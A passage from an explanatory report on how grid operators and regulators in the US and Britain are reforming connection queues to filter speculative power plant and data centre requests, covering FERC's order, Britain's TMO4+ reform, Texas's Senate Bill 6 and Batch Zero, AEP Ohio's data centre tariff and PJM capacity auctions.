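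- A developer that withdraws pays a penalty, which increases as the process goes on. Kirkland & Ellis' *FERC Issues Sweeping, Landmark Reforms to Generator Interconnection Processes* notes an exemption for projects whose costs have risen by 25 per cent since the previous group study.

FERC's final order relies on land and money as proof that developers are serious. FERC had considered accepting other evidence, such as a contract to sell their power, but dropped this after objections.

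The total capacity in US queues fell from a peak of nearly 2,600 GW at the end of 2023 to 2,061 GW two years later. Developers withdrew more than 750 GW in 2025 alone. Berkeley Lab says the reforms may have contributed, along with market conditions, but that it is too early to fully understand the reforms' effects.

The regional figures don't settle whether FERC's order shrank the queues. California's queue halved from 363 GW in 2023 to 182 GW in 2026, according to S&P Global (2026), while the queues in Texas and the Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central states, grew. The growth in Texas fits the theory that the order shrank queues, because most of the Texas grid is outside FERC's jurisdiction, but the Southwest Power Pool's queue grew even though it has to follow the order. PJM opened its first group under the new rules only in 2026.

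The clear-out may also be temporary. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) counted 245 GW of withdrawals and 224 GW of new applications in the first half of 2026. A later edition reported that PJM's new group of applications had briefly pushed the national total back above 2,000 GW by August. It will take several more years to learn whether a larger share of the new applicants build their projects.

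### Britain's two tests

Ofgem approved a more drastic reform, known as TMO4+, in April 2025. It replaced "first come, first served" with "first ready and needed, first connected". The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs the British grid, applied the new rule to the whole existing queue as well as to new applicants.

A project that passes two tests receives a "Gate 2" offer, with a confirmed place in the queue and a connection date. A project that fails either test receives a "Gate 1" offer with no fixed date and can apply again later.

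The first test is readiness, which power plant developers show with the same evidence as data centre developers. The second is strategic alignment, meaning that the country needs the project. The government's Clean Power 2030 Action Plan sets out how much of each technology Britain should have by 2030 and by 2035, and NESO used these figures as limits. Solar farms, onshore wind farms and batteries also faced regional limits.

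Arrival order did not disappear completely. Where too many solar farms were ready, for example, NESO chose those that had applied earlier.

Some ready projects passed the second test automatically, even if their technology was over its limit. These "protected" projects were either due to connect by the end of 2026 or well advanced, for instance with planning permission. NESO could also make exceptions for novel technologies and projects that take unusually long to build. Five projects applied and none qualified, according to NESO's *Connections Reform Detailed Results Data* (2026).

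### What left the British queue

Britain's old connection queue held more than 700 GW of generation and storage, about four times what the country needs by 2030, according to NESO's *Connections Reform Results*. NESO's *Connections Reform update* (December 2025) put the new queue at 283 GW. It also listed 217 GW of projects that were ready but did not fit the government's plan, including 153 GW of batteries and 36 GW of solar.

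The rest of the breakdown is in a NESO data file. Anthony at GridteamAI (2026), in *Grid queue cut to 283 gigawatts, dates slip*, a newsletter article for building contractors, reports these figures from it:

| Why the project has no connection date | Capacity (GW) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Developer chose a Gate 1 offer | 205.7 | 37% |
| Developer did not apply for the new queue | 127.3 | 23% |
| Ready, but not needed under the plan | 217.3 | 39% |
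| Not ready | 4.5 | 1% |

The total, 554.8 GW, is larger than the drop from 700 GW to 283 GW, so NESO appears to have counted the two on different bases, but the shares are still informative. Developers chose to give up about 60 per cent of this capacity, and nearly all the rest exceeded the government's limits. Hardly any failed the readiness test, although the test may have deterred some developers from applying.

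NESO has not published developers' reasons for opting out. National Grid (2026) tells customers of its local networks in Britain that a Gate 1 project has no milestones and that its developer gets back the security it has lodged. Opting out could therefore let a developer with doubts recover its money and try again later. Some of the 333 GW was probably speculative, but some may just have been behind schedule.

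Protection weakened the limits considerably. NESO gave places to 83 GW of batteries, all of them protected, although the government plans for only 23 to 27 GW by 2030. Ofgem acknowledged the surplus in *Strategic energy planning and connections reform in 2026* (2026) and said it may need to act.

Protected projects did not always keep their connection dates either. Ofgem's *Update on delays to connection dates for some TMO4+ Protected Projects* (2026) reported that 340 projects had qualified to keep their existing date and connection point, but that 210 of them (62 per cent) would have one or the other changed. Only one project had to move its connection point, and the other changes were to dates. About 135 of the delays were at least partly due to the network, and 75 were due to the developers. NESO and the network owners asked to be excused from their obligation to honour the original terms.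 Ofgem refused, but accepted that they could not offer dates they knew to be impossible.

The new offers are also late. NESO told developers in *Delivery pipeline outcomes* (2025) to expect them by mid-2026, but Ofgem (2026) later gave a date of mid-March 2027 for the final phase.

Ofgem and NESO also have a fee in reserve, in case weak projects stay in the new queue. If more than 6.5 GW of projects drop out for missing their first milestone by the end of 2030, they can require generation developers that have not yet reached that milestone to lodge security. The security would start at £2,500 per MW and rise to £10,000 per MW, or from £250,000 to £1 million for a 100 MW project. A developer that gave up before the milestone would lose the security.

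### What does not carry over to data centres

The biggest difference is that a data centre developer can request power in many places for a single facility. Power plant developers also make multiple requests, but a solar farm in one county does not usually replace one in another, and a developer may build both if both are profitable. Johnston and colleagues found that PJM developers with several projects in the same entry group completed all or none of them 64 per cent of the time, which suggests that they judged each project on its merits. The evidence is not conclusive, because the researchers could identify the developer for only 43 per cent of projects.

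If a company applied in five regions for one 300 MW data centre, the queues would show 1,500 MW of demand, of which 1,200 MW would never exist. FERC's land rule stops a developer from using the same site for several requests, but the developer could still take options on five sites. Each application could also look ready to the grid company that receives it, which may not know about the other four.

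Britain's second test has no equivalent for data centres either. The government has planned how many gigawatts of batteries it wants but has set no such limit on demand, so NESO treated every ready demand project as needed. Only the readiness test could exclude demand projects, and it had removed very little generation. The new queue includes 99 GW of demand, more than twice Britain's peak demand. Ofgem has since proposed a commitment fee and milestones specifically for data centres.

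Finally, the same fee is a much smaller share of the cost of a data centre than of a solar farm. At $20,000 per MW, a 300 MW site would pay $6 million. This is about 1.3 per cent of the cost of building a solar farm of that size, at the $1.5 million per MW that Johnston and colleagues use, but about 0.2 per cent or less of the cost of a £2.85 billion data centre.

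## Texas: hundreds of gigawatts of requests and the rules written to sort them

Texas is now trying land rules, deposits and group studies on data centres themselves. Requests in its queue of large loads grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 474 GW by July 2026, more than five times the record peak demand on its main grid. During that period, the state passed a law on large loads, and ERCOT, the grid operator, began replacing one-by-one studies with a group study. The governor then paused new connections until ERCOT had audited the applicants, and there was no sign by late November that the pause had ended.

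### How the queue passed 400 GW

Hobbs (2025) counted about 226 GW of connection requests on 18 November 2025 in *System Planning and Weatherization Update*, a presentation to ERCOT's board. ERCOT had received 225 new requests that year, compared with 152 in the previous three years combined. Many were for more than 1 GW at a single site.

In March 2026, ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) reported another 137 submissions totalling about 140 GW, or roughly 1 GW each. The queue passed 410 GW at the start of April. RTO Insider's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue Hits 410 GW* (2026) attributes this to a wave of requests submitted by Oncor, a Texas network company. The 474 GW figure comes from ERCOT's testimony to the state senate on 29 July, according to POWER Magazine's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026).

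The record for peak demand stood at 85,508 MW from August 2023 until 22 July 2026, when demand reached a provisional 91,134 MW. New power plants are arriving far more slowly than requests for power. According to Hobbs, about 23 GW of capacity joined the grid in 2024 and 2025.

Most of the queue consists of projects that have barely started the process. In its monthly report for April, ERCOT (2026) divided a total of 445.8 GW by stage:

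| Stage | Capacity (GW) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| No study submitted | 321 | 72% |
| Under ERCOT's review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Planning requirements met | 22 | 5% |
| Approved to energise, but not operating | 3.2 | 1% |
| Operating | 5.9 | 1% |

The first row can't all be treated as speculative, because it includes capacity that ERCOT reviewed but did not approve. That capacity stays there until someone finds a way to connect it or the customer cancels. Jeff Billo, an ERCOT vice president, told the board that some requests might be speculative and that others might be stuck in the network companies' backlogs. New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW* reports that ERCOT often knew only a request's megawatts, timing and rough location, and that some projects had no confirmed connection point.

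Sites that ERCOT has already approved to energise also use less than they asked for. By July, it had approved 9,456 MW, but the sites' individual peaks that month added up to 4,370 MW, or 46 per cent of the approved amount (ERCOT, 2026). (The 5.9 GW in the table is higher because it uses each site's highest draw in any month.) Planners therefore can't treat even an approved request as a forecast of what a site will draw in the next year or so. The gap doesn't show that developers exaggerated, because some of these sites are presumably still installing equipment.

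### Cheap entry and who used it

A company could join the queue by filling out an information form, according to the Texas Tribune. The agreements and security described earlier came only after the studies. Matthew Boms, head of the Texas Advanced Energy Business Alliance, a trade group, told the newspaper that speculators were joining the queue without doing the work needed to finance and build a data centre.

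ERCOT had designed the process for 40 to 50 projects. Once there were hundreds, new applications nearby could make a study outdated almost as soon as engineers finished it. This gave serious developers a reason to apply early too.

Data centres made up 72.9 per cent of the 226 GW of requests in the queue in late 2025 and cryptocurrency mines 8.8 per cent, according to *Texas large load requests up 270% in 2025 on data center growth* (Wang, 2025). Sites combining the two accounted for another 1.2 per cent, and the rest were hydrogen plants and other industry. When the queue had just passed 200 GW, 80 projects were for more than 1 GW each, according to Henry's *Large Load Update*, an article from the body that monitors grid reliability in Texas. By July 2026 the data centre share had risen to about 90 per cent.

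ERCOT and representatives of the data centre industry agree that many of these projects will never be built. KSAT's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026) reports two common reasons, that projects lack finance and that they lack a compute offtaker, a customer that will use or rent the computing capacity. A project that lacks either may be a speculative claim or a sincere plan that isn't viable, and nobody can tell which from an information form.

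The requests still fed into official planning. ERCOT's preliminary forecast in April put peak demand at 367,790 MW in 2032, with more than 250,000 MW of it from large loads. ERCOT said at the time that the figure was probably too high. It plans new lines from this forecast, so an inflated queue can lead to spending on them.

### Senate Bill 6 and its rules

Texas's main legal response is Senate Bill 6, which took effect on 20 June 2025. It gives the Public Utility Commission of Texas, which oversees ERCOT, until 31 December 2026 to write the detailed rules. In August, POWER Magazine listed five sets of rules, two of them complete. The table shows the Act's main requirements and those that ERCOT and the commission have added.

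| Subject | Requirement | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Applies to loads of 75 MW or more | In force since June 2025 |
| Study fee | At least $100,000 for the first study | Set as a minimum in the Act |
| Land | Proof of site control before ERCOT studies the project | Checked from August 2026 |
| Security | $50,000 per MW to enter the first group study | 24 July 2026 for most projects |
| Duplicates | Disclosure of substantially similar requests elsewhere in Texas | Part of the application standards |
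| Backup power | Disclosure of on-site generation that could meet at least half of demand | Part of the application standards |
| Forecasts | Minimum information before ERCOT counts a project | Rule adopted in February 2026 |
| Sharing a site with an existing power plant | Commission approval before the two can be metered together | Rule adopted in March 2026 |

The study fee is small for a project of this size: at the minimum, a 300 MW site would pay about $333 per MW. The security for the same site would be $15 million. Unlike the fee, it rises with the size of the request, so a developer that needed 300 MW but asked for 600 MW would have to post another $15 million. Jessie Horn, a lawyer for the commission, called the security an incentive to "rightsize" a project, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*.

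The duplicate rule is weaker because it requires a developer to disclose similar requests in Texas but does not prohibit them. It also doesn't cover requests in other states, where developers of large loads often file for the same project. It could still help ERCOT avoid counting one data centre twice if developers answer honestly and the network companies compare their lists. ERCOT has not published how many duplicates it has found.

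Senate Bill 6 also makes a new connection less firm. If the grid is so short of power that ERCOT orders rolling cuts, network companies must include large loads energised after 31 December 2025, unless those loads are critical. In an emergency, ERCOT may also tell certain large loads with their own backup generators to draw less from the grid, but only after it has used most of the reserves it buys in the market, and only once the commission has defined an emergency. These duties protect other customers but probably do little to deter speculation, because a company that means to sell its place in the queue will never run the site through an emergency.

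The forecast rule limits the damage from speculative claims. A network company must now submit a minimum set of information about a project before ERCOT includes it in the demand forecast. A developer with only an information form can stay in the queue, but planners are less likely to build a line for its project.

### How Batch Zero chooses projects

ERCOT calls its first group study Batch Zero. Its board adopted the rules on 2 June 2026, and the commission approved them on 18 June. The rules will eventually replace the older process. ERCOT says it is the first American grid operator to study large users and allocate capacity to them in groups.

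A project needs to show progress to enter the batch process. ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026) describes "base load", which includes projects that completed a study under the old process and met set criteria. Other projects that qualify are classed as "studied load". Judging by the names, ERCOT appears to take base load largely as given when it works out how much the grid can supply to studied load.

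Most developers had to lodge their security by 24 July, five weeks after the commission approved the rules. Their signed statements that they met the criteria were due on 7 August, according to the calendar in ERCOT's (2026) May report.

In September, ERCOT released its first results. This breakdown comes from the National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*:

| Preliminary result | Projects | Capacity (GW) |
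|---|---|---|
| Base load | 204 | 66.4 |
| Studied load | 158 | 127.9 |
| Excluded from Batch Zero | 373 | 302.2 |

The first two rows add up to 194.3 GW, more than twice the record peak. KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026) gives a slightly lower total of 191.8 GW for the same 362 projects, and quotes an ERCOT official who warned that disputes would change the numbers. The full table totals 496.5 GW, more than the July queue, even though it lists only 735 projects and the queue had over 1,800. ERCOT must have counted the two on different bases, so the difference between them is not meaningful.

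Projects excluded from Batch Zero, the first round, remain in the queue. Billo said that the vast majority of data centres in the queue would be eligible for later groups, which will face new requirements that ERCOT plans to set in 2027. Any capacity allocated in Batch Zero will no longer be available to the excluded projects.

ERCOT also intended to check the developers' statements. According to Inside Climate News, a developer must prove control of its site, for instance with a lease or purchase agreement, and show purchase orders or delivery schedules for equipment that takes months or years to obtain. ERCOT staff will visit sites due to energise soon. Projects that do not respond or that fail these checks will lose their place in Batch Zero.

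These checks should catch a company with no land and no money, but not necessarily a well-funded powered-land firm, because the checks described do not require a committed buyer for the computing capacity. Such a firm could lease a field, order transformers and post the security without having a customer. It would still stand to lose far more than under the old process, and repeating this at five sites in the hope of selling one would be expensive.

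### The August 2026 pause

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott told ERCOT and the commission to audit every data centre going through the connection process before any more could proceed. In his letter, he cited the size of the queue and the data centres that had ignored a state survey of their water and power use. By August, only 28 companies had answered the water survey sent out in April.

ERCOT announced the same day, in its *Update Regarding Batch Zero Timelines and Processes* (2026), that it would miss the 7 August deadline for telling network companies how it had classified their projects. It also stopped permitting data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more to energise.

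The pause had large exemptions. Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026) lists three: sites under construction that already had approval to connect, sites that generate their own power and don't need the grid, and sites in the parts of Texas that ERCOT does not serve. The second exemption rewards off-grid construction, which would make AI harder to govern through electricity. A law firm's note on Mondaq, *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), advised developers in a hurry to consider starting operations without going through ERCOT.

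On 21 September, Abbott also paused state environmental permits for data centres. The permit pause ended in mid-November, after ERCOT finished collecting information on community impacts. As of 28 November, the National Law Review had found no public notice that the grid pause had ended.

The audit has two parts. In the first, ERCOT checks whether the large projects in Batch Zero meet the entry criteria. It had planned to do this through spot checks during the study, but the governor's order moved the checks to the start. By mid-September it had requested documents from 231 large users. The second part is a survey of 461 data centres on subjects such as water, cooling, public subsidies, on-site power and ownership. It covers 247 projects of at least 75 MW and 214 between 25 and 75 MW.

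The smaller group matters because a developer can avoid Senate Bill 6 by staying under 75 MW. In April, ERCOT knew of 157 users of that size, including cryptocurrency miners. The later count of 214 data centres could mean that developers are choosing smaller sites to avoid the rules, but it could equally reflect ordinary growth or a more thorough search. Nobody appears to have checked whether any of the 214 are parts of a larger project.

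ERCOT had not published the audit's findings by 3 December, so there was still no figure for how many Batch Zero projects had failed. Its reports were due on 10 December, and the commission was to discuss them publicly a week later. ERCOT had announced the response rate, which KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports was 95 per cent of the projects in the audit.

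That is a large improvement on 28 companies, most likely because of the threat of losing a grid connection. The two surveys went to different groups, and the second came with far more political pressure, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, it is some of the best evidence so far that a government can get information from data centre developers by making a connection depend on it.

Developers were much less willing to let the public see their answers. ERCOT had promised to keep individual responses confidential, then asked the developers of more than 400 projects whether it could publish theirs. By 3 December, the developers of six projects had agreed. ERCOT thought the request for exact coordinates was part of the problem and offered to publish the county instead, but it refused to let developers choose which other answers to release.

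### Objections from developers and residents

Developers object mainly to the uncertainty. They had just been through a rushed rule change and deposited large sums when the governor stopped the process. Bryan Clark of the law firm Bracewell (2026) pointed out that developers also don't know what rules will apply after Batch Zero. A company that ordered equipment to prove it was ready may now have to store it.

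In ERCOT's defence, it consulted widely on the rules, holding more than 80 meetings and receiving over 290 written comments, and its committee of industry representatives recommended them unanimously. The commission's chair, Thomas Gleeson, defended the pause by arguing that the audit would give everyone more confidence in Batch Zero. ERCOT said in August that it still aimed to finish the study by its original deadline of April 2027. At least 43 companies building data centres publicly supported Abbott's order, although they had good reason to stay on friendly terms with the officials who would decide on their connections.

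Residents worry mainly about cost, reliability and the effect on their land. A June poll by the University of Texas and the Texas Politics Project found that 56 per cent of respondents opposed data centres in their own communities. Some also object to the new high-voltage lines. The Sierra Club's *Texas Transmission Series Part 1* (2026) reads ERCOT's December 2025 figures as showing a real risk that power reserves will be too low from 2028, but adds that the figures are tests of different scenarios rather than predictions. If most of the queue is speculative, the shortage may never come, but households could end up paying for lines that nobody uses.

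Texas addresses cost in a draft standard contract, which the commission's staff published for comment on 5 November. The customer would pay the full cost of its own connection equipment and make a non-refundable contribution to the transmission equipment needed to connect it. It would also owe a minimum bill based on the peak demand in its contract, whether or not it used the power.

Gina Hinojosa, then a state representative running against Abbott, said the audit came late and did not use all of his powers. She won the election in November and has promised a moratorium on data centres when she takes office. Lawmakers have also filed several bills to restrict data centres, so even projects that pass the audit may face another pause.

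### Claims removed and claims postponed

The queue more than doubled between November 2025 and July 2026, after Senate Bill 6 took effect but while many of its rules were unfinished. Some companies may have hurried to apply before joining the queue became more expensive, although ERCOT's figures can't show why they applied. A few cancellations lowered the total slightly in February and early March, but ERCOT did not explain them.

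Batch Zero had a much larger effect, which seems to have come mostly from developers deciding for themselves whether to apply. Clark estimated that they had submitted about 205 GW for the study. If that is right, ERCOT turned away only around 11 GW of it, and most of the 302 GW of exclusions were projects that never tried to qualify. Britain's power plant developers mostly made this decision themselves too, but the Texan developers have not withdrawn. They apparently lose little by waiting for a later group, so Batch Zero has so far improved the order of the queue without shortening it.

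The effect of the security is hard to judge separately, because developers had to meet the other entry criteria at the same time. It clearly did not limit entry to what the grid can supply. If every project in Batch Zero lodged $50,000 per MW, the total would be about $9.7 billion, and developers were apparently willing to risk that on requests totalling more than twice the record peak demand. Some developers presumably expect ERCOT to offer less than they asked for, which would give them a reason to ask for too much, even at $50,000 per MW.

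The pause delayed ready and speculative projects alike but removed none, so any permanent reduction will have to come from the document checks. The draft contract might do more to deter speculators. Besides the minimum bill, it would let ERCOT reallocate a customer's capacity in certain circumstances, and the commission's staff have asked whether it should prohibit customers from transferring the contract. A strict ban would hurt firms that secure power in order to sell it, though they might get around it by selling the company that holds the contract.

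## Ohio: a tariff that makes data centres pay for the capacity they request

Ohio already has a minimum bill of the kind that Texas has drafted. AEP Ohio, which supplies much of central and southern Ohio, introduced it in July 2025 as part of a tariff (a utility's published terms for a class of customer) for data centres. Developers had asked the utility for more than 30 GW before the tariff, and seven months after it took effect they had signed contracts for 5.6 GW. This is the nearest thing to a before-and-after test of requiring financial commitment, although the tariff may not explain the whole fall.

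### The halt in central Ohio

In March 2023, AEP Ohio stopped signing agreements with new data centres in central Ohio. Peak demand there was about 4,000 MW, including 600 MW from data centres, and customers had already signed contracts that would add 4,400 MW by 2030. The area imports its electricity over high-voltage lines, and the company feared that much more demand would cause blackouts.

Developers could still join a first-come, first-served list without signing anything. By 2024, more than 50 customers had requested over 30,000 MW at about 90 sites. The state regulator, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio, gives these figures in its order approving the tariff, a copy of which Walmart (2025) later filed in a Florida rate case.

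### What the commission approved

AEP Ohio applied to the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) for stricter terms in 2024, and two groups then proposed rival settlements. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and several trade associations backed one. Supporters of the other included AEP Ohio, the commission's staff, Walmart and the state's consumer advocate. On 9 July 2025, the commission voted 5–0 for AEP Ohio's version, with a change to the rules on collateral (PUCO, 2025).

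| Subject | Approved tariff | Technology companies' proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | New data centres above 25 MW | Any new load above 50 MW, if AEP Ohio proves that the local grid lacks capacity |
| Minimum share of contracted demand | Up to 85% | Up to 75–85%, with lower shares for longer contracts |
| Contract length | Ramp of up to 4 years, plus 8 years | Ramp of up to 4 years, plus 8, 10 or 12 years |
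| Capacity counted in each year of the ramp | At least 50, 65, 80 and 90% | At least 30, 50, 70 and 90% |
| Early exit | Five years after the ramp, for three years' minimum charges | After year 5, 7 or 9, with a one-year fee on the shortest contract only |
| Study fee | $10,000–100,000 | $10,000 |
| Transfer of capacity to another customer | Up to 25%, with no profit | Up to 50% |

The ramp is the period in which a new site builds up to its full demand. Data centres with existing contracts kept their old terms unless they expanded by more than 25 MW.

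*Data Center Tariff*, AEP Ohio's own summary, sets out the financial requirements for customers. A customer needs credit ratings of at least A- from S&P and A3 from Moody's, and more than ten times the required collateral in cash. If it lacks either, it must provide a guarantee or collateral equal to half its minimum charges over the whole contract.

A developer must also control its site before AEP Ohio will study the project, but an option to buy or lease the land is enough. After the study, the developer has 60 days to sign. If it then cancels, or delays by more than a year, it must reimburse AEP Ohio for the full cost of construction. The minimum charges start only when the site is energised, so this reimbursement is the main deterrent for a developer that might never build.

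### A 200 MW customer that uses half

Suppose a data centre contracts for 200 MW but never draws more than 100 MW. Once the ramp is over, AEP Ohio bills it each month for its actual demand or a minimum, whichever is higher. The minimum is the larger of two figures:

- 85 per cent of its highest billed demand in the previous 11 months. Based on actual use, this is 85 MW.
- 57.5 MW plus every megawatt of contracted capacity above 75 MW, up to a limit of 85 per cent of the contract. The sum is 57.5 + 125 = 182.5 MW, which the limit reduces to 170 MW.

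The customer therefore pays demand charges on 170 MW, including 70 MW that it does not use. Under the old terms, it would have paid for 120 MW if the minimum was 60 per cent, as AEP, the utility's parent company, says, or 130 MW if it was 65 per cent, as the law firm Vorys says. The new tariff adds 40 or 50 MW to its bill.

With a four-year ramp, the customer can first leave the contract after year nine, and the exit fee is another three years of minimum charges. The customer therefore owes minimum charges for all twelve years of the contract, even if it closes the site early.

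A witness for the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, calculated that 6,407 MW of data centres, paying for at least 60 per cent of their contracted demand for eight years, would contribute about $2.1 billion in transmission charges at present value, or about $330,000 per MW. Scaling this to 85 per cent gives a rough figure of $460,000 per MW, or $93 million for the 200 MW customer. If the customer had to post half of this as collateral, it would need about $230,000 per MW, more than four times the security for Batch Zero in Texas. The true sum would probably be higher, because this estimate leaves out the ramp.

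### The technology companies' objections

The companies objected mainly that the tariff singles out data centres. Ohio law prohibits a utility from charging customers differently for the same service in substantially the same circumstances. The companies argued that a 100 MW factory puts the same demand on the grid as a 100 MW data centre. They also pointed out that AEP's sister utilities in Indiana and West Virginia had agreed to terms that covered all large customers.

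The commission replied that a utility may treat customers differently if it has a reasonable basis. Data centres run near full capacity day and night, so they can't easily move their demand away from peak hours. They also share business risks. A sudden gain in computing efficiency, for example, could reduce demand at many of them at once, while demand from a mix of factories is less likely to fall all at once. This is a fair argument for treating a group of data centres as riskier than a varied group of factories, but a less convincing reason to exempt a single very large factory, which could also leave an expensive line without a user.

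The companies also said that AEP Ohio had not proved its grid was short of capacity. It had produced only a one-page summary of three scenarios. The commission accepted the summary alongside testimony from AEP Ohio's planners, and found that even a fraction of the 30,000 MW would overload the network.

A third dispute concerned the size of the minimum payment. The Data Center Coalition's witness argued that a 60 per cent minimum was ample because it would raise $2.1 billion, while one new high-voltage line would cost $1.2 billion. AEP Ohio answered that it might need three lines. On the witness's assumptions, an 85 per cent minimum would raise about $3 billion, enough for two such lines but not three. The calculation depends heavily on how much gets built, and the order contains no figure showing that 85 per cent is the right level.

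Amazon's witness wanted more flexibility because engineers design a data centre for extreme conditions, such as a heatwave, and its actual peak demand is usually lower. The commission answered that a customer that forecasts accurately will pay the same as any other large user. In practice, this means the customer has to keep its peak above 85 per cent of its contracted capacity. It also can't protect itself by requesting too little, because AEP Ohio may seek permission to suspend service if the customer's demand exceeds the contracted capacity by more than 1 MW.

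Several opponents called the halt unlawful and said it had pressured data centres to accept AEP Ohio's terms. Google complained that AEP Ohio had waited more than a year to tell the commission about it. The commission considered the halt reasonable but ordered the company to end it when the tariff took effect.

In its one concession on finance, the commission let a backer with a strong balance sheet meet the collateral requirement on a developer's behalf if the backer also signs the contract. But it refused to let customers transfer half their capacity, because it feared an illegal market in grid connections. Under the approved tariff, both sides of a transfer must declare that no money has changed hands beyond specified costs. As with the ban that Texas is considering, owners might get around this by selling the company that holds the contract.

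### From 30 GW to 5.6 GW

The reported fall from 30 GW to 13 GW is accurate but covers only the first stage. AEP (2025) told PJM, whose region includes Ohio, that developers had paid for studies of 13.0 GW by 8 September 2025. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further* describes the next stage, based on a letter AEP Ohio sent to the commission on 12 February 2026.

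| Stage | Central Ohio (MW) | All of AEP Ohio (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| On the list before the tariff | More than 30,000 | Not given separately |
| Paid for a study | 9,808 | 13,023 |
| Signed a contract | 4,842 | 5,642 |

The 30,000 MW were all around Columbus, while the 13 GW and 5.6 GW include projects elsewhere. The fall within central Ohio was therefore about 84 per cent, steeper than the usual comparison suggests. The starting figure is uncertain, however. AEP's slides for PJM put the whole Ohio queue at 38 GW.

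Of the 25 GW of requested capacity that dropped out in central Ohio, about 20 GW did so before the study, when developers had to pay at most $100,000 per site and show control of the land. The fee was about $300 per MW for an average-sized site. Far higher fees deterred few power plants in Johnston and colleagues' model, but the model left out developers who never expected to build. Ohio's developers also knew that a long contract would follow the study, so some may have left because of the contract rather than the fee.

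More than half of the capacity that reached the study stage dropped out after AEP Ohio presented service plans and financial terms, according to The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). These developers had already found land and paid a fee, so this second drop is better evidence than the first that the contract itself matters. But they may also have left because of what the studies revealed, such as a late connection date.

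The second drop also shows the danger of counting projects too early. AEP's forecast for PJM had multiplied the 13 GW by the 85 per cent minimum to get 11.1 GW of future demand, before any of those customers had signed. In early February 2026, the Ohio Manufacturers' Association accused AEP Ohio of including at least 3.3 GW of "paper demand", according to Energy Central's *Manufacturers say AEP Ohio still inflating data center demand after halving forecast*. Within days, AEP Ohio reported contracts for less than half of the 13 GW. Planners can use the minimum payment to estimate how much capacity a customer will pay for if it signs, but not to predict whether it will sign.

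### How much of the fall did the tariff cause?

AEP Ohio says the tariff filtered out speculative projects, as intended. But the company is judging its own policy, and the original list of requests is a poor baseline. Requests had accumulated for more than two years, and developers had little reason to withdraw the ones they no longer needed. Developers would probably have dropped many of them as soon as anyone asked for confirmation, even without a minimum bill. Critics say the original figure was too high. WOWO's *Data Center Energy Demand Dispute Heads to Ohio Supreme Court* reports that the dispute has reached the state's Supreme Court.

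Some developers may have gone elsewhere. During the case, One Power, an Ohio energy company, argued that data centres could easily locate outside AEP Ohio's territory. A bill in the state legislature would extend similar terms to other Ohio utilities, according to WVXU's *Ohio House bill would extend data center tariff to rest of state* (2026), but developers could still choose another state. No published study has traced the missing 25 GW, so the share that moved is unknown. The halt may also have driven some projects away before the tariff existed, in which case the before-and-after comparison overstates the tariff's effect.

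Other projects that left the list may have turned to on-site generation, but there is no count of them. A group of electricity retailers told the commission that AEP Ohio was trying to arrange such supplies for data centres in central Ohio during the halt. The tariff allows behind-the-meter generation, but a customer that relies on it to stay within its contract must have equipment that can cut its demand instantly.

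In March 2026, AEP Ohio (2026) announced plans for the largest new project, a 10 GW data centre campus at Piketon, in southern Ohio. The developer, SB Energy, has promised to pay for $4.2 billion of new transmission lines. The Trump administration says that new gas plants will supply all the power, according to WYSU's *AEP expects to double total power needed by 2030* (2026). *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending* (Howland, 2026) reports that by October AEP was counting a 10.4 GW SB Energy project in Ohio among its contracted loads. That project alone is nearly twice the size of everything in the February letter. Strict payment terms evidently did not end interest in building in Ohio, though a project with federal backing is not typical.

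The tariff may also have excluded smaller builders that had sound plans. Amazon or Google can probably meet the credit and cash tests, but a new company with a good site and a real customer may have to provide tens of millions of dollars in collateral. The rule about financial backers helps such a company only if it can find a backer.

Sites on the original list averaged about 330 MW, and those that reached the study stage averaged about 360 MW, so the first stage does not seem to have removed mainly small sites. But a small firm can propose a large site, and AEP Ohio's published totals do not show which kinds of company signed.

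It is also too early to know how many of the signed projects will be built. AEP Ohio expects them to enter service by 2030, and none can use the exit clause until at least five years after its service begins.

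## PJM and the federal regulator: duplicate requests, demand forecasts and capacity prices

AEP Ohio's forecasts affect people far outside Ohio because the company is in the region run by PJM, the largest grid operator in the United States. The region covers 13 states and includes northern Virginia's cluster of data centres. AEP's forecast of 11.1 GW was about twice what customers had signed for five months later. PJM uses forecasts like this one to decide how much generating capacity the whole region has to pay for.

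FERC, the federal regulator, has spent much of 2026 pressing PJM and five other grid operators to write rules for large loads, partly to deter speculative and duplicate requests. Its authority is limited because the states control much of what happens between a utility and a data centre.

### From a request to a higher bill

A developer applies to the local utility, which includes the project in the list of large loads it sends to PJM each year. PJM decides how much of the list to count in its forecast of peak demand. It then adds a reserve margin to the forecast and holds an auction, in principle three years ahead, to buy that much generating capacity. PJM pays every successful power plant the same price per megawatt to be available for one year, so a higher forecast can raise both the amount of capacity PJM buys and the price of all of it.

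The auctions for 2026/27 and 2027/28 had a price floor of about $175 and a cap of about $325 per MW per day, according to PJM's *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path* (2026). At the cap, capacity for a 300 MW data centre costs about $36 million a year, before reserves. If the data centre is never built, other customers pay for that capacity. Mistaken forecasts could cost them much more by raising the price of all the capacity PJM buys. A rise from the floor to the cap would add $5.5 billion a year for every 100,000 MW, though it would take far more than one unbuilt data centre to cause that.

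But phantom demand doesn't always raise the price. The 2027/28 auction fell 6,600 MW short of what PJM needed for a reliable supply, according to Jones Day's *FERC Issues Anticipated Order On Data Center Co-Location In PJM Region* (2026). It was the first such shortfall in PJM's history. In a shortage this large, the price is likely to reach the cap, and more phantom demand can't push it higher. Removing phantom demand would lower the price only if it closed most of the gap, which would take about 22 sites of 300 MW.

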